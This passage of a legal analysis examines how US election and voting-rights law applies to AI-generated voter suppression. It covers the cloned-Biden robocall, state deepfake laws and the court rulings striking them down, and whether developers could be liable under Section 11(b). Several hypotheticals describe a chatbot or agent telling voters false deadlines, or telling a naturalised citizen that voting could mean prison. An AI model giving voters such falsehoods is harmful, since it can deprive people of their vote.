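This clause is wider than the central one in two ways. First, the user need not know that any particular statement is false. Suppose someone tells a chatbot to make up 500 polling places and sends out the list without reading it. Some of the addresses may happen to be right, and the sender could not say which were wrong, but the intent to produce falsehoods would be enough. Second, the clause does not require the user to spread the material or intend to, so a court could in principle issue an order while the messages were still on the user's computer.

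The person who uses the system must have both intents. Carpenter, who ran ElevenLabs' software, denied knowing Kramer's plans, so a court would have to decide whether Kramer had "used" the software by hiring Carpenter. ElevenLabs only supplied it. A plaintiff might argue that a company running a model on its own servers "uses" the model every time the model generates a recording. Even if a court agreed, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the company itself intended to produce false information and to keep people from voting, and nobody has suggested that ElevenLabs intended either.

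The bill's test is therefore harder for plaintiffs to meet than the knowledge test that Judge McAuliffe applied to the robocall companies. A developer that ignored a precise warning about a customer would know a good deal, but it could still say that it was indifferent to whether anyone voted. Because the bill requires intent, a company would not violate it by carelessly releasing a voice-cloning tool with no safeguards, or if its chatbot gave a voter the wrong deadline by mistake.

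AI agents create another gap in liability. A user who asks an agent only to reduce Democratic votes intends to impede voting but may not intend to produce anything false. If the agent produces something false without being asked, the user lacks one of the two required intents and the developer lacks both.

Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) anticipated part of this problem in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, a Brennan Center report published five months before the date on the House bill. They wanted deceptive-practices laws to expressly cover developers when the design or release of a tool leads to falsehoods about where, when or how to vote, and the developer meant to deter voting. The developer would not need to know that a specific claim was false. They worried that someone could easily train a model on baseless election claims and then plead ignorance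 of its output.

That amendment would close a small loophole, because it would still apply only to developers that want to suppress votes, and a commercial company with millions of customers has little reason to. For ordinary developers, the same report recommends that federal and state law require reasonable care to prevent certain foreseeable harms to voters and elections. This recommendation is much closer to the product-liability view and the AI LEAD Act than to anything in the deceptive-practices bill. The report also suggests that Congress clarify that Section 230 does not protect generative AI companies.

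Chiacchiaro proposes a middle course in which AI providers would be responsible for meeting standards but not for users' misuse. Under such a law, a voice-cloning company that checked the speaker's consent as required would not be liable even if a customer evaded the check, while a company that skipped the check would be liable for skipping it. This approach has worked fairly well against phone companies, as the FCC's $1 million settlement with Lingo showed.

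California already imposes a technical duty of this kind. Panditharatne and colleagues describe the California AI Transparency Act as the first American law to require watermarks in AI-generated images, audio and video. A watermark would help investigators trace a recording, but a voter who heard the recording over the phone would not hear the watermark.

### What the state deepfake laws cover

State legislatures have done far more than Congress, but mostly about problems other than voter suppression. Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, transcribed committee hearings on the new deepfake laws to find out which dangers concerned legislators. They talked about election security, their own reputations, and the public's access to true information. Older laws dealt with intimidation, voter suppression and fraudulent fundraising. Goldberg concludes that deepfakes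 pose a different kind of risk and that the new laws are necessary. The finding means, though, that the older laws still provide most of the protection for a voter who receives a false polling date.

Chiacchiaro's comparison of the 14 state laws in force in May 2024 also supports this view. The laws covered only audio, video or images depicting candidates or other political figures, so they did not apply to text-only output. None placed responsibility on the maker of the AI tool.

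Later laws often explicitly exempt the toolmaker. Alabama's law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "creator" as a candidate, committee or other person who prepares AI-generated political material and has it disseminated. The definition excludes broadcasters, internet providers, online services and any "provider or developer of any technology" used to generate the media, to the extent that they only help distribute a customer's material.

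This exemption mostly repeats what Alabama's prohibition already implies. The prohibition applies to any "person" who distributes deceptive media or agrees with someone else to distribute it. The word "creator" matters mainly for the rules on disclaimers. A developer whose software makes a recording and delivers it to the customer has not distributed anything. To break the law, the developer would also have to act within 90 days of an election, know that the media falsely represented someone, and intend both to harm a candidate and to change how people vote.

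Other states draw the line in other places:

- In Washington, the sponsor of the message is liable. The medium that carries it is not, unless it removes a disclosure or alters the message.
- Wisconsin exempts broadcasters and other carriers unless they are the political committee responsible for the message.
- The Texas law that Chiacchiaro surveyed covers only videos, so it would not apply to a faked voice on the telephone.
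- Minnesota makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake without the depicted person's consent in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. The offence covers people who are reckless about whether the item is fake, and the law has no special exemption for platforms.

Industry lobbyists have worked to keep the exemptions. Miller (2025), in *Tech industry pushes for carveouts in state election deepfake bills*, reported that nearly two dozen states were considering election deepfake bills early that year and that almost all of the bills protected online platforms, though bills in Connecticut and Maryland did not. TechNet, a trade group, asked Connecticut's legislators to make clear that only the person who created and shared a deepfake would be liable, not the tool or platform. A Connecticut business association warned that advertising platforms might sell less time to election advertisers.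 The Center for Democracy and Technology objected that ordinary people could face criminal charges for leaving out a disclaimer they did not know was required.

TechNet's request was prudent, but the Connecticut bill applied to people who knowingly distributed unlabelled AI images to influence voters. That description fits a campaign or a social network better than a company that makes an image generator.

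A text message that gives the wrong election date falls outside all 14 laws that Chiacchiaro surveyed, and outside Alabama's, because it does not depict anyone. Minnesota's law might cover a cloned voice telling people to stay at home, since the caller wants to influence the result. In Alabama, the prosecutor would have to show that the caller meant to damage a candidate, and someone in Kramer's position would probably repeat his argument that Biden was not on the ballot.

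Some laws directly target false voting instructions. Panditharatne and colleagues name Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia as states with laws similar to the federal bill, and say that Michigan had recently considered one. New Hampshire's voter-suppression statute, which Kramer's jury considered, forbids knowingly using deceptive information to deter people from voting. Because such laws concern the lie and the liar's purpose, they apply equally to a chatbot's text and a photocopied flier, and do not ordinarily apply to a developer.

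### The free-speech rulings

The main objection to new laws is that the First Amendment protects political speech, including much false political speech. Courts have accepted this objection in challenges to one of California's deepfake laws and, at a preliminary stage, to Montana's.

California had the most ambitious law. Assembly Bill 2839 prohibited materially deceptive audio or visual media about candidates in the 120 days before an election. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots, voting machines and voting sites if they were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Christopher Kohls, a satirist who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) noted that another California law, which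 requires candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements, remained in effect.

Mendez made his decision final in August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

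California met the first requirement, as Mendez accepted that deepfakes endanger elections, citing the New Hampshire robocall. The law failed the second because it covered too much speech and nearly anybody could enforce it. Any recipient of a deceptive item could seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it. Mendez thought this would make almost anyone a "censorship czar". He also faulted the state for not showing that fact-checking, public education and existing laws would be inadequate. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his remark that such problems "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat".

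Supporters of these laws have two replies. *California Court Decision Misses the Mark on the Threat of Political Deepfakes*, which Public Citizen published after the 2024 ruling, argues that a deepfake does more than make a false claim because it shows a candidate apparently saying the words. Viewers have less reason to doubt what seems to be a recording than a rival's accusation. The other reply, which California's expert gave in court, is that this kind of misinformation spreads too fast for governments to counteract. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that crowd-sourced labels on social media can counter it. That may be right for a parody that circulates for weeks, but nobody can attach a label to a phone call, and a correction after election day does not help someone who has already missed the vote.

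A companion law, Assembly Bill 2655, would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election. Mendez struck it down too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), but he relied on Section 230 and did not rule on the free-speech question.

Minnesota's law has survived so far, mainly on procedural grounds. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it. In January 2025 the trial judge refused to suspend the law, and a federal appeals court agreed later that year, without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The courts reasoned that Kohls's videos were parodies the law did not cover, and that Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency. The social network X has also sued. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the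 state's attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss that suit, arguing that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution.

The Montana ruling came in the middle of the 2026 campaign. The state's 2025 law applies to deceptive AI-generated content only in the 60 days before an election, according to KTVH's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). A political committee called Accountability in State Government and a former Republican legislator, Dan Bartel, wanted to send voters AI-generated advertisements. Their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which had also represented plaintiffs in California, argued in *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* that the law restricted speech by viewpoint, compelled people to print government-written disclaimers, and used standards vague enough to invite political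 enforcement.

Montana's election regulator tried to narrow the dispute. On the day of the August hearing, HLLI announced that he had conceded that the committee's earlier mailers were protected satire. Judge Susan Watters ruled for the plaintiffs anyway on September 16, twelve days after the 60-day window opened. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that she found their fear of enforcement legitimate because of complaints during the primary and the regulator's own actions. She also found the law likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). But her order protects only Bartel and the committee, so the state can still try to enforce the law against others. Even so, Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, expected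 that Montanans might see more AI in the remaining weeks of the campaign.

None of these cases concerned a duty on the company that built the AI. The closest test is of another Minnesota law, which bans "nudification" software that turns photographs of real people into fake nude images. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, challenged it. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that the trial judge refused to block the law, finding that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state". MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court temporarily blocked it in October. The temporary block does not settle the constitutional question, but if a state cannot stop a company from offering software for fake nudes, which almost no one defends,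 it would struggle to impose duties on a general voice-cloning tool that satirists and campaigns use lawfully.

### Why a ban on false voting instructions may fare better

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court heard the case of a local water board member who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime, and the court struck the law down by six votes to three. The justices in the majority did not agree on one opinion, but they agreed that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because the speaker knows it is false. Governments may still punish lies that do a recognised kind of harm, such as fraud, perjury and defamation.

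A lie about the election date fits that exception more easily than a lie about a candidate. It can deprive the listener of a vote, much as a fraudulent seller deprives a buyer of money. It is also easier to judge, because the date is in the official calendar. Whether a candidate "wants to defund the police" is a matter of argument, and a government that rules on it is taking sides in the campaign.

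The Supreme Court came close to endorsing the distinction in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). It struck down Minnesota's ban on wearing political clothing and badges at polling places, because officials had no clear way to tell what counted as political. Some of the challengers had worn buttons saying "Please I.D. Me", though the state did not require identification. In a footnote, the court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". Lower courts need not follow this remark, because the decision did not depend on it, but they rarely ignore a statement this direct.

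Mendez took the same view in the California case, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He mentioned narrower laws that California might have written, including one limited to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. He cited Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar who is sceptical of most restrictions on campaign lies but thinks a ban on lies about election procedures might pose fewer problems.

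The federal bill would meet several of Mendez's objections. It covers a short list of verifiable topics, requires both knowledge and intent, and would apply whichever party the lie helped. A person who misunderstood the rules on voting after a felony conviction, which confuse lawyers in some states, would not be liable. Neither would someone who joked that one party votes on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday, unless a court found that they meant to keep people from voting. Only the U.S. Attorney General or an aggrieved person could sue, and nobody could collect damages.

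The bill still has weak points. Mendez also suggested limiting the law to speech that actually causes interference, coercion or intimidation, but the bill requires only the intent to impede. The clause on AI goes furthest, since it could apply to a false notice that the user never sends. The bill's narrow subject is a better defence than one of the findings offered to support it, which relies on *Garrison v. Louisiana*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision that a knowingly false statement does not enjoy constitutional protection. *Garrison* was about defamation, and *Alvarez* later rejected the idea that such language applies to every deliberate lie.

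Because it is so narrow, the constitutionally safest law would cover only part of what happened in New Hampshire. It would cover a call that gave the wrong date in anybody's voice. Legislators would need a deepfake law to address a call in the president's cloned voice that gave no false information about voting and merely told Democrats not to bother, and that law would face all the difficulties California's did. They might do better to treat that call as impersonation. In the California case, EPIC compared the state's law with existing laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, though it conceded that California's went further.

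### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

If a state set duties for developers, Congress could displace them, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Lawyers call this preemption.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and White House advisers to draft a federal law to override them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect on those laws depends on the lawsuits and on Congress.

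In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. It also recommended barring states from regulating AI development at all. The proposal would leave in place general laws that do not single out AI, such as those against fraud.

Under such a law, New Hampshire could still prosecute Kramer, and Kansas could still punish someone who used a chatbot to write false polling notices. But a state could not make ElevenLabs pay because a customer used its software for an illegal robocall. A rule requiring voice-cloning companies to check a speaker's consent might survive the first restriction, because it concerns the company's own conduct, but the company would argue that the second restriction bars it as a regulation of AI development. When a chatbot invents a registration deadline, there is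 no third party and nobody has broken the law. The voter might still have an ordinary negligence or consumer-protection claim if the courts treated those as general laws.

Supporters of the proposal say that a developer can't build a different model for each of fifty states, and that the person who commits the wrong should be held responsible. The second argument applies the sender-only view nationwide. It would be easier to accept if Congress replaced the state duties with a federal one, but the deceptive-practices bill, as written, does not place such a duty on ordinary developers.

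The administration has acted without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. News searches through early December 2026 found no similar federal action against a state's election-deepfake law.

They also found no sign that Congress had enacted either the White House's proposal or the deceptive-practices bill. Like the AI LEAD Act, that bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Until Congress acts, states can still regulate within the limits that the First Amendment and Section 230 set.

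## Does a false message without a threat count as intimidation?

Congress has not banned lies about how to vote, so people challenging a suppressive message in federal court have to rely mainly on laws against voter intimidation. Those laws fit a caller who warns that police will be waiting at the polls, but they fit a false election date much less well, because a voter who believes it is mistaken rather than afraid. Kramer's call fell somewhere between these two cases.

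### The elements of Section 11(b)

Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act bars private citizens and officials from intimidating, threatening or coercing anyone "for voting or attempting to vote", and from trying to intimidate, threaten or coerce them. It also protects people who urge or help others to vote. The act defines voting to include every step needed to make a vote effective, including registration. A plaintiff does not have to prove violence or a racial motive.

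Congress did not define "intimidate", "threaten" or "coerce", so lawyers turn to dictionaries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiff-Appellant* (2024), which the department filed as an outside party in a Georgia case, used a 1966 Webster's dictionary. In that dictionary, to intimidate is to make someone "timid or fearful", to threaten is to promise "punishment, reprisal, or other distress", and to coerce is to restrain or dominate a person, "nullifying individual will or desire". The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns for free speech, preferred the definitions a federal court in Louisiana used in 1966, under which to coerce is to "restrain by force" or to compel.

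The choice of dictionary definition can affect whether deception counts as intimidation. If the definition requires force, it doesn't cover a voter who stays home because a caller falsely told her that the election is tomorrow. If it includes nullifying a person's will, a lawyer could argue that the lie did that to her wish to vote.

Courts judge the conduct by how a reasonable voter who knew the context would react. Plaintiffs do not have to show that any particular voter felt afraid or stayed home, so three people who saw through the fake Biden call could still sue over it. One voter's fear is also not enough to prove intimidation.

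After the 2020 election, a group called the United States Election Integrity Plan sent volunteers to question Colorado voters at their homes. In the resulting court case, Yvette Roberts testified that two people wearing badges marked "Colorado election" knew her name, phone number and party, and asked whether the people she lived with were citizens. She found the visit intimidating but said it would not keep her from voting. The trial judge decided that the visit was not objectively intimidating.

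In *Colorado Montana Wyoming State Area Conference of the NAACP v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit accepted that this was a permissible view of her evidence, but ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly dismissed the group itself from the case. The judge had then limited evidence about the group's conduct as an organisation, including messages in which members discussed carrying weapons while they canvassed. The appeals court refused in August to reconsider, according to *Right-wing group loses bid to block new trial in Colorado voter* (Hausmann, 2026).

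### Whether the sender must mean to intimidate

The Justice Department argued that Section 11(b)'s main ban does not depend on the defendant's purpose. An earlier law, Section 131(b) of the Civil Rights Act of 1957, forbids the same acts only when someone commits them "for the purpose of interfering with" another person's right to vote. Congress left those words out of Section 11(b) in 1965. The House committee wrote in its report on the 1965 act that "no subjective purpose or intent need be shown", and Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach told Congress that the law would treat people as intending the natural consequences of their acts.

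The U.S. Department of Justice had taken the same position a year earlier in its *Brief of the United States on the Constitutionality and Interpretation* (2023), and it did so again in the Colorado case, according to the League of Women Voters. Several trial courts have agreed.

There is some authority on the other side. *Olagues v. Russoniello* (1986) concerned a federal investigation of people who had asked for ballots in Spanish or Chinese. The Ninth Circuit wrote that the plaintiffs had to show that officials meant to intimidate them. The Supreme Court later vacated the decision because the dispute had become moot, so it is not binding precedent.

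The speaker's intent may still matter under the First Amendment. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot convict someone for making threats unless the person was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. The Justice Department conceded in a footnote that the First Amendment may require an "additional showing" when the alleged intimidation consists of speech. The Colorado defendants argued that liability required proof of recklessness, and the Tenth Circuit sent the case back without deciding the point.

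An attempt is different because the word ordinarily implies that a person is trying to achieve something. In criminal law, an attempt requires the intent to commit the offence and a substantial step towards it. The department proposed using the same two elements by analogy under Section 11(b), which originally carried both criminal and civil penalties. Kramer would meet that test if he meant to frighten or pressure voters into staying at home, because sending the calls was plainly a substantial step.

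### Laws that require a purpose or a conspiracy

Section 11(b) is the broadest federal law on voter intimidation. The others require proof of purpose, of an agreement between at least two people, or of both.

| Law | What it forbids | Must the defendant have a purpose? | Must two or more people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(b), Voting Rights Act of 1965 | Intimidating, threatening or coercing people over voting, or attempting to | Disputed for the main ban; probably yes for an attempt | No |
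| Section 131(b), Civil Rights Act of 1957 | The same acts | Yes, to interfere with the right to vote | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 594 (criminal) | The same acts, in elections for federal office | Yes, to interfere with the right to vote or to influence the choice of candidate | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 241 (criminal) | Conspiring to injure, oppress, threaten or intimidate people in the exercise of a federal right | Yes | Yes |
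| Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, 42 U.S.C. 1985(3) | Conspiring to use force, intimidation or threats to stop citizens supporting a federal candidate | Yes | Yes |

Violating Section 594 carries up to a year in prison. The law applies to elections held at least partly to elect a federal candidate, so it may not cover a presidential primary like New Hampshire's.

Section 241 carries a much heavier penalty, up to ten years in prison in most cases, and its wording is broader. A prosecutor who can prove a conspiracy may rely on "injure" or "oppress" and need not show that anyone made a threat. In *Anderson v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court applied it to people in West Virginia who had frightened nobody but had conspired to cast fictitious votes.

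The Ku Klux Klan Act lets victims sue conspirators for damages. Judges disagree about how threatening conduct must be to violate it. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation cited a 2024 ruling in California that interpreted "force, intimidation, or threat" in light of the Klan's murders and whippings, and concluded that Congress had meant something far worse than "tweets and public statements". A federal judge in New York had already applied the same act to a robocall.

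### False warnings about voting by mail

Jacob Wohl and John Burkman, whose unpaid FCC fine is on the same list as Kramer's, were behind that robocall. In August 2020 they had a company send a recording to about 85,000 phone numbers, targeting Black neighbourhoods. The woman on the recording made false claims about voting by mail. She warned that it would put people's personal details in a public database, which the police would use to track down people with old warrants and credit-card companies would use to collect debts. She also said federal health officials wanted the database to find people for mandatory vaccination.

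The recording warned listeners of harm from the police, creditors or the government, not from Wohl or Burkman. It was therefore not a threat if a threat has to be a promise that the speaker will cause harm.

Judge Victor Marrero, of the federal district court in Manhattan, rejected a narrow reading of Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*. In October 2020 he ordered Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman to send a corrective call to the people who had received their robocall. In March 2023 he ruled against them without a trial, on a full record of evidence. He held that Section 11(b) covers messages that a reasonable recipient would see as a threat of injury meant to deter voting. Under his ruling, that injury can be legal trouble, economic harm, surveillance or the release of personal information. He also noted that the call had no "outlandish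 details" that would lead an ordinary listener to dismiss it.

Marrero concluded that the statute was narrow enough to survive a free speech challenge because it does not punish mistaken falsehoods. Context shows whether a false statement was intimidating. In his 2020 ruling, he had compared the calls to the Klan's methods, writing that telephones and computers could "serve the same deleterious ends" as burning crosses.

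In April 2024, New York Attorney General Letitia James, who had joined the suit, announced that Wohl and Burkman had agreed to pay $1 million, or $1.25 million if they did not pay at least $105,000 by the end of that year. The lower figure is more than 40 times the New Hampshire judgment against Kramer.

Although *Wohl* does not bind other courts, it is the best authority for treating a lie as intimidation, because the defendants contested the case and the judge ruled on evidence. Its reasoning would apply equally to an AI-made recording with the same script. But the lie in *Wohl* warned people that something bad would happen to them if they voted by mail.

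### The argument over "save your vote"

Kramer's script did not mention the police or debts. The plaintiffs' intimidation claim depended on its instruction to Democrats to save their vote for November, which the plaintiffs took to mean that anyone who voted in January would lose the right to vote in the general election.

Judge McAuliffe held that the complaint plausibly alleged an attempt to "intimidate or coerce the recipients into not voting". In the passages of his order that the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire later quoted, he referred to "false information and implicit threats" in the calls. He identified two supposed consequences of voting in the primary, that it would affect the person's vote in November and that it would undermine Biden's re-election campaign.

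Magistrate Judge Saint-Marc relied on that reasoning, and the injunction she drafted forbids Kramer from making voters "fearful or reluctant" to vote. Reluctance is a much lower standard than fear, and it more accurately describes the call's intended effect.

The Coolidge Reagan Foundation had urged the court to dismiss the claim. It argued that a reasonable listener would have understood the message as political advice that Democrats did not need to vote in the primary because their votes would matter more in November. It said the Constitution protects a person's right to say that an election does not matter and to persuade others not to vote in it. The foundation added that judges should assume voters know the basic rules of elections, and should not measure political speech by how the most ignorant or fearful listeners might react.

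The foundation also argued that a deceptive call is not a threatening one. Other parts of the same section of the Voting Rights Act punish certain false statements, which suggests that Congress knew how to ban lies when it wanted to. The foundation relied on *Willoughby v. County of Albany* (2006), a New York case about people who interfered with others' absentee ballots. One woman felt "scared and pressured" by a man who came to her home with her husband's ballot. The judge accepted that the evidence could show that the defendants had "misinformed, defrauded, tricked, or deceived" voters, but found no act of compulsion and rejected the Section 11(b) claim.

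The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire's *Plaintiffs' Response to Amicus Briefs of the Coolidge Reagan Foundation* (2024) argued that the court must ask how the message would strike a reasonable voter, not whether a lawyer can think of an innocent meaning for it. That voter would have heard the president's voice using one of his favourite words, on a call that seemed to come from a respected local Democrat. The plaintiffs also argued that the recording did more than tell people not to bother voting, because it "clearly represented" that if they voted in the primary they would lose their vote in November.

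The recording never said that a person could vote only once, and a listener could take "save your vote" as a figure of speech, so it did not clearly misstate the voting rules. The plaintiffs had a stronger argument about the impersonation, which made listeners more likely to misunderstand the message and less likely to realize their mistake. A listener who would have ignored that advice from a stranger had reason to wonder whether the president knew something about the rules.

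Even on the plaintiffs' reading, however, the call is a weaker example of intimidation than Wohl's. People who fear arrest or debt collectors are afraid of what someone will do to them, whereas people who think they can vote only once this year are making a choice based on bad information. "Coerce" covers the second group only if it has a broad meaning, and *Willoughby* supports a narrower one. McAuliffe's ruling was preliminary and Kramer defaulted, so no court has tested this reading of the call against evidence and a determined opponent.

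Finally, the foundation argued that the primary was not an election under the Voting Rights Act because the Democratic National Committee had refused to sanction it. Kramer's lawyers made a similar point at the criminal trial. The argument is weaker here because the act's definition of voting expressly includes primaries. The plaintiffs replied that New Hampshire's ballots were still votes, since the committee's dispute with the state party was about the order of the nominating calendar.

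### The vote-by-text posts

Douglass Mackey's fake advertisements contained no threat or warning. In the week before the 2016 election, Mackey, who had about 58,000 Twitter followers under the name Ricky Vaughn, posted images styled like Hillary Clinton's advertising that invited her supporters to avoid the queues and vote by texting "Hillary" to a five-digit number. One image showed a Black woman and another was in Spanish. Prosecutors said that people had texted "Hillary" or something like it from at least 4,900 phone numbers, though this does not show how many people believed the posts or failed to vote.

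Mackey's false messages would not have frightened people who believed them, so prosecutors charged him under Section 241 with conspiring to injure people in the exercise of their right to vote. In January 2023 the trial court refused to dismiss the charge, accepting that the law could cover a plot to trick people out of their votes. A jury convicted him that March, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

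The Second Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Mackey* in July 2025 and ordered an acquittal. The prosecution's evidence of an agreement came largely from private Twitter groups in which other people discussed making and spreading such images. Mackey had belonged to some of the groups, but the judges found too little proof that he had seen or joined those discussions. Posting the images himself was not enough, even if he had meant to stop people from voting, because Section 241 punishes conspiracies, which require an agreement between at least two people.

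The court did not need to decide anything else, so it left open whether deceiving voters without threatening them can "injure" them under Section 241, whether the statute gave Mackey fair warning that his posts were a crime, and whether the First Amendment protected those posts. Prosecutors can still rely on the trial court's view that the law covers deception, but no appeals court has endorsed that view in a case like this one.

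AI widens the gap left by the conspiracy requirement. In 2016, a disinformation campaign of any size usually needed people to design, revise and spread the images, and each helper was a possible conspirator. One person can now do most of that work with an image generator and automated accounts. A chatbot that helps with the planning is not a legal person, so the user has not made an agreement with anybody.

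Section 11(b) has no such requirement, but it probably does not cover Mackey's posts. They would violate it only if tricking people into thinking they have voted counts as coercing them. That reading would turn the law into a general ban on lies about voting, which the sponsors of the deceptive-practices bill are asking Congress to enact.

### A false accusation sent to someone else

The Georgia dispute is about falsehoods that the defendants sent to officials instead of voters. True the Vote, a Texas group that campaigns against alleged election fraud, used a Georgia law that lets voters challenge the eligibility of others in their county. Before the U.S. Senate runoffs of January 2021, it compiled a list of more than 360,000 supposedly ineligible Georgians and looked for local volunteers to sign the challenges. It eventually submitted about 260,000, according to the Justice Department's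 appeal brief. The plaintiffs also objected to the group's offer of a $1 million reward for evidence of illegal voting, according to *Georgia Voter Intimidation Challenge*, a case summary from Democracy Docket, a news site that covers voting lawsuits.

Fair Fight, a voting-rights group founded by the Democratic politician Stacey Abrams, sued under Section 11(b) with several voters. In January 2024, after a bench trial, the federal court ruled for the defendants in *Fair Fight Inc. v. True the Vote*. The judge said the list "utterly lacked reliability". But he held that each county election board's independent decision whether to pursue the challenges broke the chain of causation between True the Vote and any voter who felt intimidated.

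The Justice Department urged the Eleventh Circuit to reject that reasoning. It argued that Section 11(b) does not require causation, since it also forbids attempts, which can fail. It also argued that an intermediary does not excuse a defendant who could foresee what the intermediary would do. With so many challenges, some boards were bound to act on some of them, and eligible voters would then learn that they had to prove their right to vote. The department compared this to swatting, in which someone makes a hoax emergency call to send armed police to a victim's home and is responsible even though the police decide whether to go.

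Its reading of "attempt" followed from this. Someone who files a challenge knowing it is false, or consciously risking that it is, gives a court evidence that he wants to frighten an eligible voter. Filing it is also a substantial step, so the attempt is complete even if the board rejects every challenge. This mattered in Georgia because the judge had written that the list "verges on recklessness".

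If the department is right, a false statement that contains no threat can still violate Section 11(b) when it leads to events that would frighten a reasonable voter. The argument would do little to help a voter who was only told the wrong date, because that voter would have nothing to fear.

The Eleventh Circuit heard the appeal in May 2025. Democracy Docket lists it as ongoing, and searches in early December 2026 found no decision. The department filed its brief under President Biden and may take a different view now.

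### Whether a developer could "attempt to intimidate"

Section 11(b) applies to companies. The Tenth Circuit held that an unincorporated group is a "person" under it, and the general federal definition the court cited also lists corporations. An AI developer could therefore be a defendant. Identifying what the developer would have done that the law forbids is much harder, and no court is known to have applied Section 11(b) to an AI developer.

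The ban on attempts is a poor fit because an attempt requires intent, and nothing suggests that ElevenLabs wanted any Democrat to stay home. A plaintiff might borrow the Justice Department's argument about recklessness and say that a company attempts intimidation if it keeps serving customers it knows are using its voices to frighten voters. But the department was writing about people who had filed the false accusations themselves. It is reasonable to suspect that people who accuse a stranger without caring whether the accusation is true want to cause that stranger trouble. A company's indifference to what its customers do is weaker evidence of intent, because the company probably just wants their money.

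The main ban is a greater risk for developers if it does not require intent. A plaintiff would then have to show only that the company's conduct would intimidate a reasonable voter. Selling voice-cloning software would not do that by itself, so the plaintiff would also have to rely on what a customer did with it and argue, as the department did in Georgia, that someone else's decision does not break the chain of causation.

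That argument works less well for a developer than for True the Vote. In Georgia the alleged wrongdoer started the process, and election officials continued it as part of their duties. In New Hampshire the company provided a lawful service, and the wrongdoer acted afterwards. Courts are usually more willing to excuse the earlier party when the later one commits a deliberate wrong. Wohl and Burkman also used another company to place their calls, but the script was theirs.

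The other federal laws are even less likely to apply to a developer. Section 594 and Section 131(b) require a purpose of interfering with voting, while Section 241 and the Ku Klux Klan Act require an agreement. A customer who accepts a website's terms of service has not agreed with the company to keep anyone from voting. In Mackey's case, the Second Circuit found insufficient proof of an agreement even though he belonged to some of the private groups where others were planning the posts.

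The result could be different if the AI system wrote the frightening message itself. Suppose a naturalised citizen asks a company's chatbot how to register to vote, and it repeats the lie from the 2006 letters that immigrants who vote can go to prison. That answer could well frighten a reasonable voter, and no malicious user prompted it. If the main ban applies regardless of purpose, the citizen could argue that the company intimidated her.

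The company would have good defenses against a claim over a single mistake. It could argue that it was trying to answer her question, and that Marrero upheld the law in *Wohl* partly because it does not cover mistaken falsehoods. If a court treated the chatbot's words as speech, the company would also cite *Counterman* to argue that she must prove recklessness.

Those answers would be much weaker if the company had left the chatbot unchanged after repeated reports of the same false warning, because it would have known that its product was telling citizens they could be jailed for voting. This is the most plausible way to bring a developer within Section 11(b), although it depends on a reading of the law that no appeals court has clearly adopted. A chatbot that kept giving out the wrong registration deadline could prevent more people from voting, but it would probably not violate Section 11(b),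 because it would not frighten anyone.

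## Who may sue under the Voting Rights Act

Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act bans voter intimidation but does not say who may sue. Section 12(d) authorises the U.S. Attorney General to sue. Voters and civic groups have also sued for decades, but judges now disagree about whether Congress gave them that right. If Congress did not, only the Justice Department can sue a developer or robocall firm for violating Section 11(b).

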